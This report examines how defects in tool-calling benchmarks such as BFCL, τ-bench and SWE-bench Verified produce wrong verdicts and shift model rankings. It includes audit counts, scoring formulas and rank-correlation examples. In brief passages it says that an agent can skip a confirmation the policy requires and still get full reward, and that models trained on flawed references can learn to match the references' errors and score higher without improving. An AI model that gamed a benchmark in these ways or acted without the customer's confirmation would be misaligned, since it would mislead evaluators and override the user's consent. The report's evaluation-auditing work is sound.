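# Errors in tool-use benchmarks: defects in schemas, implementations and reference trajectories, and their effect on model rankings

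## What a tool-calling benchmark consists of and how it scores a model

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model act through software. Developers give the model a list of functions, such as one that looks up an order and one that sends a message. Instead of answering in prose, the model can write a call, which consists of a function's name and the values to pass to it. A surrounding program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. Assistants that book travel, edit files or answer customers work this way.

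A tool-calling benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, and leaderboards rank models by how many tasks they pass. Each task is a small simulated environment with several parts. Benchmark authors often produce these parts separately, some by hand and some with a model's help, and an error in any part can affect the score.

### One request from prompt to verdict

In an invented task, a customer, Ana Ruiz, writes to an airline: "Please cancel booking B17, my plans have changed. How much will I get back?" The model receives this user request along with a *function schema* for each tool, which gives the tool's name, its parameters, their types and some explanatory text. The schema for `cancel_booking` has two parameters, a booking number and a reason, and the reason must be one of a few fixed codes.

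Besides its schema, each tool has an *implementation*, the code that runs when the model calls the tool. The model never sees this code. The code works on the starting data, which in this example is a table where Ana has two bookings, B17 and B18. She booked B17 the previous evening for 120 dollars. Some benchmarks also include a written policy. Under this airline's policy, customers may cancel for a full refund within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must get a clear yes before cancelling anything.

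A competent model looks up B17, compares the booking time with the policy and asks Ana to confirm. Once she does, it calls `cancel_booking` with "B17" and the reason "change_of_plan". The tool's code sets the booking's status to cancelled, stores the reason and the refund, and returns the refund amount. The model tells Ana that she will get 120 dollars back.

The model never sees the last two parts either. The *reference trajectory*, often called the gold trajectory or ground truth, is the sequence of tool calls recorded in the benchmark as the correct solution. For Ana, it is one `cancel_booking` call, with a note that the reply must contain "120". The *evaluator* is the program or judging model that decides whether a run passes or fails. Here it runs the reference call on a fresh copy of the starting data, compares the result with the data the model left behind, searches the reply for "120",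 and records a pass.

### Four ways of scoring

The evaluators that need the least computation check only the call. A program parses the model's output into a tree that separates the function name from the arguments, then compares both with the reference, which may list several acceptable values for an argument. Patil, Mao and colleagues used this method in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* because it does not require running every tool and so extends to thousands of functions. The same output always gets the same result. But the matching code can be incomplete. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a call identical to the reference that BFCL's matcher rejected because its table of types had no entry for "object".

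In long tasks, matching against a fixed reference can mark a call wrong only because an earlier call was wrong. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, built chains of calls in which each argument depended on the previous output. Across all the models tested, 869 calls came after an earlier mistake in the same chain, and exact matching credited none of them because the model had no way of knowing the expected values. The researchers then rescored the calls by checking whether each one continued correctly from the value the model had. On that measure, an earlier mistake cut accuracy by about 15 percent in one model and 32 percent in another. The study was small and the intervals are wide, but exact matching causes this problem regardless of the sample.

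*State comparison* checks whether the simulated database or system ends in the same state as it does after the reference trajectory. Looking up Ana's booking five times instead of once doesn't affect the result. This is more forgiving than matching calls, but only if the benchmark's designers have allowed for every acceptable final state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ask that the reference cover all the states a successful run can reach, and that the check also cover data the task should leave alone.

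Some benchmarks also search the model's reply for required text, because a database comparison doesn't check what the model told the customer. Zhu and colleagues warn that such searches can reject a reply that uses equivalent wording, accept one that negates the required text, and accept one that lists every possible answer.

A second model can also judge the run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas do this. Both benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to external tools and servers. A judging model can accept a valid solution that the benchmark's designers did not foresee, but it can also accept a confident, false claim that the booking is gone, and it may give a different verdict when it reads the same run again.

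### BFCL's multi-turn tasks

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used ranking of models by function-calling accuracy. According to the project's page, version 1 scored calls by their parsed structure, version 2 added functions from companies and open-source contributors, version 3 added multi-turn conversations, and version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

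*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines the multi-turn evaluator in the March 2026 release of the code. The evaluator's four categories share 200 conversations, which run on eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The user's messages are scripted, and each has a reference trajectory. After each turn, the evaluator runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if the public data of the two copies agree and every result returned by the reference calls also appears, in any order, among the results the model has obtained so far. If the reference makes a call and the model makes none, the turn fails.

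Extra calls therefore do not affect the score as long as the public data ends up the same as after the reference calls. Some of the state is private, such as the file system's current directory, and a mistake there goes unnoticed until a later call exposes it. The script also cannot answer questions. If Ana's request were a BFCL turn, a model that stopped to ask "Shall I cancel B17?" would fail it. Two of the categories include turns in which a function or parameter is missing and the model should not make the call, but Kovalenko and Redchych found no turn in any category that gives a model credit for asking permission.

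### τ-bench and pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent in conversation with a simulated customer. A language model plays the customer from hidden instructions that set out who the customer is, what they want and what they prefer. The agent gets the tools and a policy document for one of two businesses, a retailer (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the conversation when satisfied.

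Code enforces some of the policy, and the agent has to follow the rest itself. The airline policy has a 24-hour cancellation rule much like Ana's, but the cancellation tool does not check it, so an agent that ignores the rule can cancel a booking it shouldn't.

When the conversation ends, the evaluator computes a reward r = r_action × r_output. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference actions produce, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required text; otherwise each is 0. For example, one retail customer returns a water bottle and wants to know the savings under two options, so the agent's replies must contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

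This design makes the strong assumption that exactly one final database is correct under the policy and the customer's instructions. Yao and colleagues worked towards this by running a trial agent, reading what happened and rewording the instructions until they saw no ambiguity left. They also acknowledged that an agent can return the bottle without asking for the confirmation the policy demands and still earn the full reward in τ-bench. In BFCL, by contrast, Ana's careful agent fails for asking.

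Because both the customer and the agent vary from run to run, Yao and colleagues repeat each task and report *pass^k*, the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a model passes c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three passes in four attempts, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5 and pass^4 is 0. The better-known pass@k, common in programming benchmarks, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; here pass@2 is 1.

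Intermittent defects lower scores more as k grows. Suppose a model completes a task correctly on every run, but the evaluator wrongly fails half of those runs. The task contributes 0.5 to the model's average at k = 1 and, in expectation, only 0.0625 at k = 4.

### How an error in one part becomes a wrong verdict

A *false failure* is a successful run marked as failed, and a *false pass* is an unsuccessful run marked as passed. An error in the benchmark can cause either one for Ana's request, depending on where the error is. Each row below assumes a τ-bench-style evaluator and only one error.

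| Part | Error | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | Ana's instructions do not settle which booking she means | The model asks, the simulated customer picks B18, and the model cancels it; the reference cancels B17 | False failure |
| Function schema | The description leaves out the fixed codes for the reason | The model cancels B17 with the reason "plans changed", which differs from the code in the reference | False failure |
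| Implementation | `cancel_booking` reports success but changes nothing | A model that never calls the tool, and merely promises Ana 120 dollars, leaves the same data as the reference | False pass |
| Starting data | The booking date of B17 is three days too early | The model applies the 24-hour rule and refuses; the reference cancels | False failure |
| Policy | Another rule lets agents hand refund questions to a colleague | The model hands Ana over, as the rule allows; the reference cancels | False failure |
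| Reference trajectory | The annotator typed B18 | A model that cancels B17 fails; a model that cancels the wrong booking passes | Either |
| Evaluator | The text check looks only for the characters "120" | "You will not get your $120 back" passes; "a hundred and twenty dollars" fails | Either |

An error can also make a task impossible to solve. Suppose the schema requires a whole number for the booking number, but the data holds the text "B17". A model that obeys the schema cannot cancel the booking. The evaluator is right that the booking still stands, but the fail is worthless as evidence about the model. The schema violates what Zhu and colleagues call *task validity*, which requires that a task be solvable by all agents that have the skill being tested and by no others. The crude search for "120" violates *outcome validity*, which requires that the evaluator's result truly indicate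 success.

### Faults that hide behind the reference

The parts listed in the table depend on one another, because annotators usually check a reference trajectory by running it on the benchmark's own code. If that code wrongly deducts a 20-dollar fee from Ana's refund, the tool returns 100, the annotator copies "100" into the required text, and the task appears correct. A model that repeats the tool's amount then passes, while one that follows the policy and correctly promises 120 dollars fails. The reference has to be corrected along with the code. Fixing the code alone makes the scoring worse, because the tool then returns the right amount and every correct reply lacks the required "100".

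State comparison can miss a fault in a tool. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the airline's cancellation tool never puts the cancelled seats back on sale. The evaluator runs both the reference calls and the agent's calls through this tool, so the seats are missing from both databases and the comparison finds no difference.

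A function can also have a fault that the reference doesn't trigger. *EigenData* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a BFCL function whose "auto" setting for a car's headlights turns them off. The task's reference uses "on", so replaying it would not reveal the fault, which appears only when a model chooses "auto", the other reasonable setting.

### Defective tasks and wrong verdicts

A *defective task* has an error in at least one of its parts, even if a given run never encounters it. A *wrong verdict* is a pass or fail that contradicts what the model achieved in a run. An auditor can count defective tasks without testing any model, but can count wrong verdicts only after a model has attempted the tasks. To calculate the rate of wrong verdicts, Vaghasiya and colleagues compare the evaluator's label for each run with the judgment of experts who have read the whole record, then divide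 the number of disagreements by the number of runs reviewed.

Bellibatlu and colleagues trace the steps between a fault in a tool and a changed verdict. Suppose `cancel_booking` miscalculates refunds only for bookings with checked bags. Every task whose evaluator reads the refund field is *exposed*. A run *reaches* the fault only if it cancels a booking with checked bags. Even then, the *verdict changes* only if a correct tool would have led to a different one, and it may not have, because the reference may contain the same miscalculation.

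The share of defective tasks in a benchmark can be much larger than the share of wrong verdicts or the resulting error in a model's score. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are defective. One model's runs encounter the error in 15 of those tasks, and the evaluator gives a wrong verdict in six, with four false failures and two false passes. The model's score is therefore 2 points too low. Another model, taking different routes through the same tasks, might encounter 30 of the errors or none.

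## When defective tasks change a ranking and when they only move scores

Errors that lower every model's score by the same amount don't change the ranking. Correcting a benchmark causes a *rank inversion*, in which two models swap places (as some did on BFCL), only if the errors favoured the weaker model by more than the real difference between the two.

### The score of a partly defective benchmark

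Let d be the share of tasks that are defective. Let p be a model's success rate on the sound tasks, and q its recorded success rate on the defective ones, wrong verdicts included. The model's score is

score = (1 − d)p + dq.

Take two models, A and B, where A is better on the sound tasks. The gap between their scores is

(1 − d)(p_A − p_B) + d(q_A − q_B).

If both models have the same q, the second term is zero and the gap is multiplied by 1 − d, so A stays ahead by a smaller margin. If a fifth of the tasks are defective, a 5-point lead appears as 4 points. The scores themselves may still be far off. For instance, if every model fails every defective task, no model can score above 1 − d.

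*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench with repaired tasks, gives evidence of such a ceiling. Invalid tasks had capped the scores of strong models, which were much higher after the repairs. The change of language probably didn't cause the increase, because scores on the unmodified tasks tended to be lower in Japanese than in English.

B overtakes A only if

d(q_B − q_A) > (1 − d)(p_A − p_B).

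Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks are defective, and model A passes 70% of the sound tasks while model B passes 65%. The sound tasks then give A a lead of 0.8 × 5 = 4 points in the overall score, so B ranks first only if its recorded success rate on the defective tasks is more than 4 / 0.2 = 20 points higher than A's. If A scores 30% on the defective tasks and B scores 45%, A still leads overall by 62% to 61%. If B scores 55% on them, B leads by 63% to 62%.

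The advantage B needs is A's lead on the sound tasks multiplied by (1 − d)/d, which falls quickly as defects become more common.

| Share of tasks defective | Advantage B needs against a 5-point lead | Against a 1-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 points | 19 points |
| 10% | 45 points | 9 points |
| 20% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 1 point |

A few defective tasks are very unlikely to overturn a wide lead, but they can easily determine which of two nearly equal models ranks first.

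This condition applies when auditors delete the defective tasks, because it compares the full benchmark with the sound tasks alone. If auditors repair the defective tasks instead, each model has a new success rate r on them, and its score changes by d(r − q). Two models can then swap ranks partly because one is better at the kind of task that needed repair.

### Why models differ on defective tasks

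Random errors rarely produce differences in q large enough to cause an inversion. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of model safety across countries, flipped verdicts at random in 1,000 simulations, at the observed error rates and at higher ones, and the order of the models stayed nearly the same. As the paper notes, this does not rule out systematic bias. Errors in tool-use benchmarks are often systematic.

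Some of these errors penalise careful behaviour. When a schema declares the wrong type for a parameter, a model that follows the schema fails, while one that ignores the declared type passes. A model can also fail a task by choosing an unusual but valid option, like BFCL's "auto" headlights, or by asking a scripted user for clarification. In τ²-bench, where some policy rules allow more than one defensible action, GPT-5 loses more points than other models.

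A model trained on data similar to a benchmark's may also learn to repeat the benchmark's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which rate the answers of other models. One reward model agreed with wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. This is consistent with contamination, meaning that test data had leaked into training, but also with tuning too closely to the benchmark.

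A model can also make the same mistake as an annotator by coincidence. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied agents that turn questions into database queries. For two questions, the reference query left out the keyword DISTINCT and so counted duplicates. CHESS failed both questions, while SFT CodeS-15B left out the same keyword and passed both. Correcting the reference queries reversed all four results.

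Anyone with a list of defective tasks and each model's result on each task can calculate p and q directly. For BFCL, a Stanford laboratory's AIMS *BFCL* page publishes the results of dozens of models on 4,133 items.

### Sampling error

Small gaps can also change sign with no defect at all. A benchmark contains a limited sample of the tasks its designers could have written, and another sample would give slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass/fail score s on n independent tasks as

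SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

For a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 3.5 points on 200 tasks and 7 points on 50, the size of τ-bench's airline set. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50 percent on the airline tasks is compatible with a true success rate from 36 to 64 percent. These intervals are approximate, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formula is unreliable below a few hundred tasks and recommends other methods.

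Models A and B from the earlier example have true success rates of 70 and 65 percent. On a benchmark with no defects, if their scores vary independently, B finishes ahead of A in about one comparison in four with 50 tasks and about one in eight with 200.

In practice, both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each task. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, only A passes 20, only B passes 10, and the models get the same result on the rest. A leads by 5 points with a standard error of 2.7 instead of roughly 5, and the 95 percent interval still just includes zero.

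Related tasks, by contrast, make scores less precise because they carry less information than independent ones. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this relatedness tripled the standard error. The same caution applies to BFCL's multi-turn categories, which share their 200 conversations.

Part of the error comes from the models, which can act differently each time they run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, and setting the models' sampling randomness to zero did not remove the variation. Repeated runs let a study detect smaller gaps. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, using ten runs per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably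 detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

When auditors compare rankings before and after repairing a benchmark, every change comes from the correction if they rescore stored runs. If they run the models again, which they must do when the repair changes the models' input, some of the changes come from chance.

### Kendall's rank correlation

To measure how much a whole ranking has changed, researchers often use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (no relation to τ-bench). It looks at every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

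τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Here are invented scores for five models before and after a repair:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 74 |
| B | 66 | 77 |
| C | 61 | 66 |
| D | 55 | 67 |
| E | 48 | 52 |

Five models form ten pairs. Two pairs, A and B and C and D, changed order and the other eight did not, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Every score rose by between 4 and 12 points, but τ doesn't reflect this because it depends only on order. A swap between first and second place also counts the same in τ as a swap between the bottom two.

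Many studies instead report Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on how many places each model moved. It is 0.8 for the same five models, so values of the two measures are not comparable. Counting the models that changed position is even cruder. If the leader of 30 models drops to last place, all 30 positions change, although 406 of the 435 pairs keep their order and τ is 0.87.

τ can also fall by chance when agents are rerun. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, ran the same eight agents on the same tasks in three rounds. Between rounds, τ was 0.79 to 0.86, with two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changing order. If a benchmark is repaired and the agents are rerun, a similar τ would be weak evidence that the defects had distorted the ranking.

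### Label errors in image and text test sets

The best-known early study of this question concerned classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture, text or sound. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged items whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers checked each flagged item sent for review, and they confirmed about half of the flags. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across the datasets, and about 6 percent in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

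"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" compared 34 ImageNet models before and after label correction. The overall ranking was essentially unchanged, but the ranking on the mislabelled images alone nearly reversed. On these images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had been reproducing systematic errors in the original labels.

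The formula explains how both results can hold. Images with a clear corrected label made up only 2.9 percent of the test set, so a model needed an advantage of about 33 points on them to offset each point it trailed on the rest. Northcutt and colleagues used the same weighted average to calculate how models would rank if such images were more common. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 once these images reached 9 percent of the set, because it would then need an advantage of only about 10 points on them for each point it trailed on the rest.

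The reversal on the mislabelled images may be partly due to how the researchers selected them. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50's predictions to flag possible errors, then included an image in this group when most workers preferred the algorithm's suggested label. This selection favours models that agree with ResNet-50, which itself rose from 20th to second. It does not affect the stability of the full ranking in the same way, but that stability was found on a benchmark with few correctable errors.

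### Tests on language models and agents

Later studies cover benchmarks with many more defects. Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD, a widely used database-query benchmark, and found that 48 needed correction. They ran 16 agents on the original and corrected versions. CHESS went from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to joint first, while other agents moved by as many as nine places. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.32. An unrepresentative sample does not explain the change, because the agents' ranking on the original 100 questions was close to their ranking on the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85. With 100 questions and new runs, some neighbouring agents probably swapped places by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for CHESS gaining 19 points while SFT CodeS-15B lost 4.

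Rescoring existing runs avoids the problem of new runs. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs, and its evaluator accepts a repair if it passes a set of tests, so weak tests let incorrect repairs pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and applied them to stored repairs from the top 30 agents. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously accepted repair now failed. The leader lost 16.6 points and the runner-up 12.0, which turned the leader's 1.4-point lead into a 3.2-point deficit and dropped it to fifth place. On the affected tasks alone, the former leader's score fell by 33 points and the runner-up's by 24.

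The same study also shows how the effect grows with d. When the researchers used an earlier and smaller set of additional tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), verdicts changed on only 10 tasks and the Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.98. With their own tests it was 0.82. Even the smaller correction changed the positions of 24 of the 30 agents, which reflects how close the agents' scores were more than it reflects the defects. The new tests also had defects. On 53 tasks they required details of the reference repair, and Yu and colleagues had to revise them. Leaving those tasks out gave a correlation of 0.86.

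*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) questions whether such reversals overturn anything the benchmark had established. No two of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified differ significantly in score, and stronger tests reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, close to the half expected by chance. In 11 of the 18 pairs, however, the defects measurably helped one agent more than the other. The points the two agents gained from false passes differed significantly, and by more than the gap between their scores.

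In one τ-bench case, correcting a scoring fault separated two agents that had looked equal. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced a fault that appears when an outside program scores a conversation again after it has ended. By then τ-bench has replaced the agent's database with the reference solution, so the state comparison passes almost regardless of what the agent did. τ-bench's own runner avoids this fault because it keeps the first result. Chen replayed the recorded calls of 4,320 retail runs on a clean database, and four agents lost between 24 and 34 points each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third. It had led Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.3 points, well within the error, but after correction it trailed by 8.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 15.6. The new top two remained too close to separate.

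Deleting flawed questions can change a ranking simply because a smaller test is noisier, so the effect needs to be compared with that of deleting the same number of questions at random. *BenchMarker* (2026) made this comparison for ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing questions that had leaked online, or that models could answer by a shortcut, did not change the order. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than random deletion did.

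## The Berkeley leaderboard: defects in schemas, code and reference trajectories

In *EigenData*, Chen and colleagues audited the 200 tasks in the base multi-turn category of BFCL version 3, where the model is supposed to have every function and piece of information it needs. They reported defects in 143 of them (71.5 percent). They did not count the wrong verdicts these defects caused, which could be far fewer, because many of the defects affect only models that behave in a particular way.

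### The audit and its counts

The researchers work at Eigen AI and used the company's platform, also called EigenData, in which language models audit the benchmark. One agent compares each reference trajectory with the function schemas. A second writes tests for the benchmark's functions, including some with unusual inputs, and when a function fails a test, a third decides whether the function or the test is wrong. A fourth looks for inconsistencies in the starting data.

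| Kind of error | Tasks | Share of 200 | Common forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function schema | 39 | 19.5% | Wrong parameter types, values the model cannot find out, contradictory descriptions |
| Implementation | 91 | 45.5% | Faulty logic, poor handling of unexpected input, incomplete records |
| Trajectory or evaluation | 82 | 41.0% | Wrong reference answers, checks that reject equivalent work |
| At least one of these | 143 | 71.5% | |

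The counts for the three kinds of error add up to 212, which is 69 more than the number of distinct tasks with errors, so between 35 and 69 tasks have more than one kind, depending on how many have all three. The paper's text gives 41.9 percent for trajectory and evaluation errors, but its table gives 41.0 percent, which is correct for 82 out of 200.

Chen and colleagues do not report that people checked the errors the agents flagged, and Eigen AI offers the platform as a product. But the paper prints the code or data behind eleven of the errors, so readers can check those. All eleven are real faults, though the paper misdescribes two of them.

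### Schema errors

In task 173, the user asks the assistant to cancel a support ticket. The schema for `close_ticket` declares the ticket's ID as an integer, but the data stores IDs as text, such as "ticket_001". The function compares the two values directly, so an integer never matches. A call succeeds only if it ignores the declared type and passes "ticket_001", as the reference does. BFCL does not penalise extra calls, so models that follow the schema lose points only if they don't try again with the text.

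The schema for `setCruiseControl` uses contradictory units, describing the speed to set as "m/h" and the speed it returns as "km/h". In task 79 the user asks for 65 mph, and the reference trajectory sets the speed to 65. A model that reads "m/h" as miles per hour, or just copies the user's number, will match the reference and pass. A model that resolves the conflict in favour of km/h will convert 65 mph to about 105 km/h and fail.

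Another error is in the schema for `get_order_history`, which lists the returned field as "order_history", while the code names it "history". A program that looks for the documented name will find nothing. A language model reads the whole result and can see the orders under either name, so this error probably changes few verdicts.

The audit also found tasks whose reference trajectory uses a value the model cannot discover. These defects are more serious because a model can pass only by guessing the value or having seen the answer before.

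### Errors in the code

The function `tail` shows the last lines of a file. Its code selects them by counting back from the end, but in Python, counting back zero places means starting from the beginning, so a request for the last zero lines returns the whole file. Requests for one line or more are unaffected. Users rarely want to see zero lines, and Chen and colleagues give no task where a user does.

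A more troublesome fault is in `get_zipcode_based_on_city`, which recognises a city only if the model spells it exactly as the code does. "San Francisco" returns 94016, but "san francisco" returns 00000, and so does any city missing from the code's list. The function gives no error message, so a model may pass 00000 to the function that estimates distances and get a wrong distance. The fault does not affect a model that capitalises city names in the usual way and asks only about listed cities. The audit lists 38 calls in 20 tasks as affected.

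The function `send_message` stores the recipient and the text but not the sender, and it returns the message's ID inside an unnecessary layer of nesting. The audit lists 28 tasks as affected. In most of them the faults may not affect the result, because a model that sends the right message to the right person creates the same incomplete record as the reference and passes. The missing sender matters only when the model has to tell apart messages from different people, for instance to delete one.

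The figures of 20 and 28 tasks appear to include every task that uses the faulty function, whether or not the fault can affect its result. If so, these two functions account for 28 to 48 of the 91 tasks with implementation errors, and the figure of 91 mainly measures how often the benchmark uses faulty functions.

### Errors in the references and the scoring

In task 4, the user asks the assistant to sort a file and post the result on social media. The file contains a single line, "Initial report content Unsorted data More unsorted data". `sort` reorders whole lines, so it returns this text unchanged, but the reference trajectory posts the text with "More unsorted data" before "Unsorted data". To pass, a model must rearrange the phrases itself instead of posting the tool's output.

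The reference post has three phrases in alphabetical order, which is the order `sort` would produce if each phrase were on its own line. Chen and colleagues incorrectly describe it as sorted by word. The starting data quite possibly lost its line breaks after someone had worked out the answer. An auditor could then repair the task by restoring the line breaks or by changing the reference, but the correct post would depend on which repair they chose.

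In task 10, the user asks the model to move a proposal into a folder called "Projects" and rename it. The reference trajectory moves the file first. A model that renames it first leaves the same files in the same places, but fails because BFCL also requires the results returned by the reference calls to appear among the model's results, and the two orders return different messages. A model that follows the order of the user's request, which mentions the move first, avoids the problem. Task 24 has the same fault.

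In task 75, the user wants the car's tyre pressures posted in a format that uses "XXX PSI" as the placeholder for each value and doesn't specify whether to include decimals. The tool returns 32.0 and 30.0, but the reference post contains 32 and 30. A model that copies the tool's values fails, even though its post gives the same information as the reference.

Task 28 is the other case that the paper misdescribes. The user asks for a file that gives a folder's storage use as a number followed by the word "bytes". The reference calls the storage command `du` with its human-readable option, gets "205.00 B", and writes "205 bytes". A model that calls `du` without the option gets "205 bytes" directly and writes the correct file, but fails because "205.00 B" is not among its results. The reference itself passes, and so would any model that used the option and then wrote the number in the requested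 form, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to conclude that no solution can pass.

Task 28 therefore takes points only from models that leave out the option, and not equally from every model as an impossible task would.

These reference and scoring errors seem more likely than the code errors to produce wrong verdicts. A model has to do something odd to trigger the fault in `tail`, but it runs into the errors in tasks 4 and 75 just by copying a tool's output accurately. In those two tasks it also gets no error message that might lead it to try something else.

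### From a defective task to a wrong verdict

Several conditions may have to hold before a defect changes a verdict, as with the headlight function. In task 50, the user says it is getting darker and asks the assistant to "flip on the headlights". `setHeadlights` accepts "on", "off" and "auto", but its code treats "auto" as "off".

A model fails here only if it chooses "auto" and then overlooks the result. The user said "flip on", so "on" is the more obvious choice, and a model that chooses it passes, as it should. The function returns the headlights' new status, "off", and a model that reads this can call the function again with "on" and pass.

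Finally, repairing the function has to change the verdict. Suppose a repaired "auto" setting turned the lights on in the dark. The run would pass if the function recorded their status as "on", but if it recorded "auto", the data would still differ from the reference and the run would fail until someone also changed the evaluator.

Suppose 100 models attempt this task, ten choose "auto", and four of those notice that the lights are off and correct the mistake. The defective task then causes a wrong verdict for at most six of the 100 models. It still counts in full toward the 71.5 percent figure, as does a task whose reference is plainly wrong.

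Leaderboard scores also limit how many false failures there can be. Chen and colleagues report that the model GLM-4.6 scored 68 percent across BFCL's multi-turn categories, so at most 32 percent of its verdicts were false failures. Some of its passes may also have been wrong, and the only way to find out is to read the runs, as Vaghasiya and colleagues did for a sample from BFCL version 4.

### How the tasks were made

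Patil and colleagues built BFCL overall from functions and prompts supplied by experts and users. Papers differ on where the multi-turn data came from. *Switchcraft* calls that data synthetic, and Chen and colleagues list BFCL among benchmarks that use scripted generation. But *RC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to call tools over several turns, describes the 200 conversations as human-curated.

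Both descriptions could be true if a program or model drafted the conversations and people then edited them. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, each task contains the user's requests, the starting configuration, the services involved and the reference calls. In the first conversation, the user has the assistant move a PDF report, search it for "budget analysis" and then sort it by line "for improved clarity and comprehension". Few people would sort a report by line to understand it, so the request seems to have been written to require a call to the `sort` function.

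Having people write the data would not have prevented errors. Annotators wrote the conversations in ConFETTI, another function-calling dataset, yet *Switchcraft* reports 71 corrections to the references for the dataset's 506 entries. In 14 of these cases, the reference called a function that did not fit what the user wanted.

Running the references on the benchmark's own code would also not have exposed faults like those in `setHeadlights` and `send_message`, because it shows only that a reference runs, not that the functions behave as their schemas describe.

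### How errors accumulate

A BFCL conversation passes only if every turn passes, so a defect in one turn can fail the whole conversation even if the model handled the other turns correctly. Suppose each turn of a four-turn conversation has a 5 percent chance of producing a false failure, independently of the others. A flawless model would then fail the conversation with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent.

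The scripted user makes this worse because each message is the same whatever the model did in the previous turn, and the reference continues from its own earlier actions. If a model resolves an ambiguous first request in a reasonable way that the reference does not allow for, later messages may no longer fit the model's situation.

Scoring each turn separately would limit the damage, but errors can still carry over into later turns. *Switchcraft* splits BFCL's conversations into single turns and builds the history before each one by running the reference calls. If an early reference call is wrong, every later turn has that mistake in its history, presented as the assistant's own work.

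Defects in the base category can recur in three others, which reuse its 200 conversations with a missing function, a missing parameter or a large amount of added text. Chen and colleagues audited only the base category, where they found 143 defective tasks. If every defect carried over, 572 of the 800 tasks across the four categories would be defective. The true number may differ, because the other three categories alter some turns and the maintainers have repaired the categories separately.

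Some researchers also use the references to train models. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on 100 of the 200 base tasks and used the other 100 for validation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so if the reward depends on matching the reference, the model can learn the reference's mistakes. On a task like the one with the tyre pressures, it would learn to write 32 instead of 32.0. It might then score higher on BFCL without getting better at using tools.

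Salesforce worked with the Berkeley team to make the *BFCL Audio Benchmark*, which tests voice assistants on rewritten versions of existing BFCL requests, including multi-turn ones. A rewritten request can keep the original answer, including any errors in it.

### What the maintainers fixed and what they kept

The multi-turn tasks have needed repairs almost from the start. The project's README, which G-REPA's *Gorilla* reproduces, dates BFCL version 3 to 21 September 2024. The maintainers published a new release in early January 2025. Its notes, available as SourceForge's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025), list at least nine changes whose titles mention a fix or revamp of the multi-turn data.

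These changes covered the base conversations, the expected answers and the function descriptions. The maintainers fixed the missing-parameter category in one change and the missing-function and long-context categories in another. A later change revised the "augmented" data, which apparently means these derived categories. Two more changed how the evaluator scores multi-turn tasks. An outside contributor also corrected parameter types in the expected answers. Chen and colleagues later found the same kind of mismatch in `close_ticket`.

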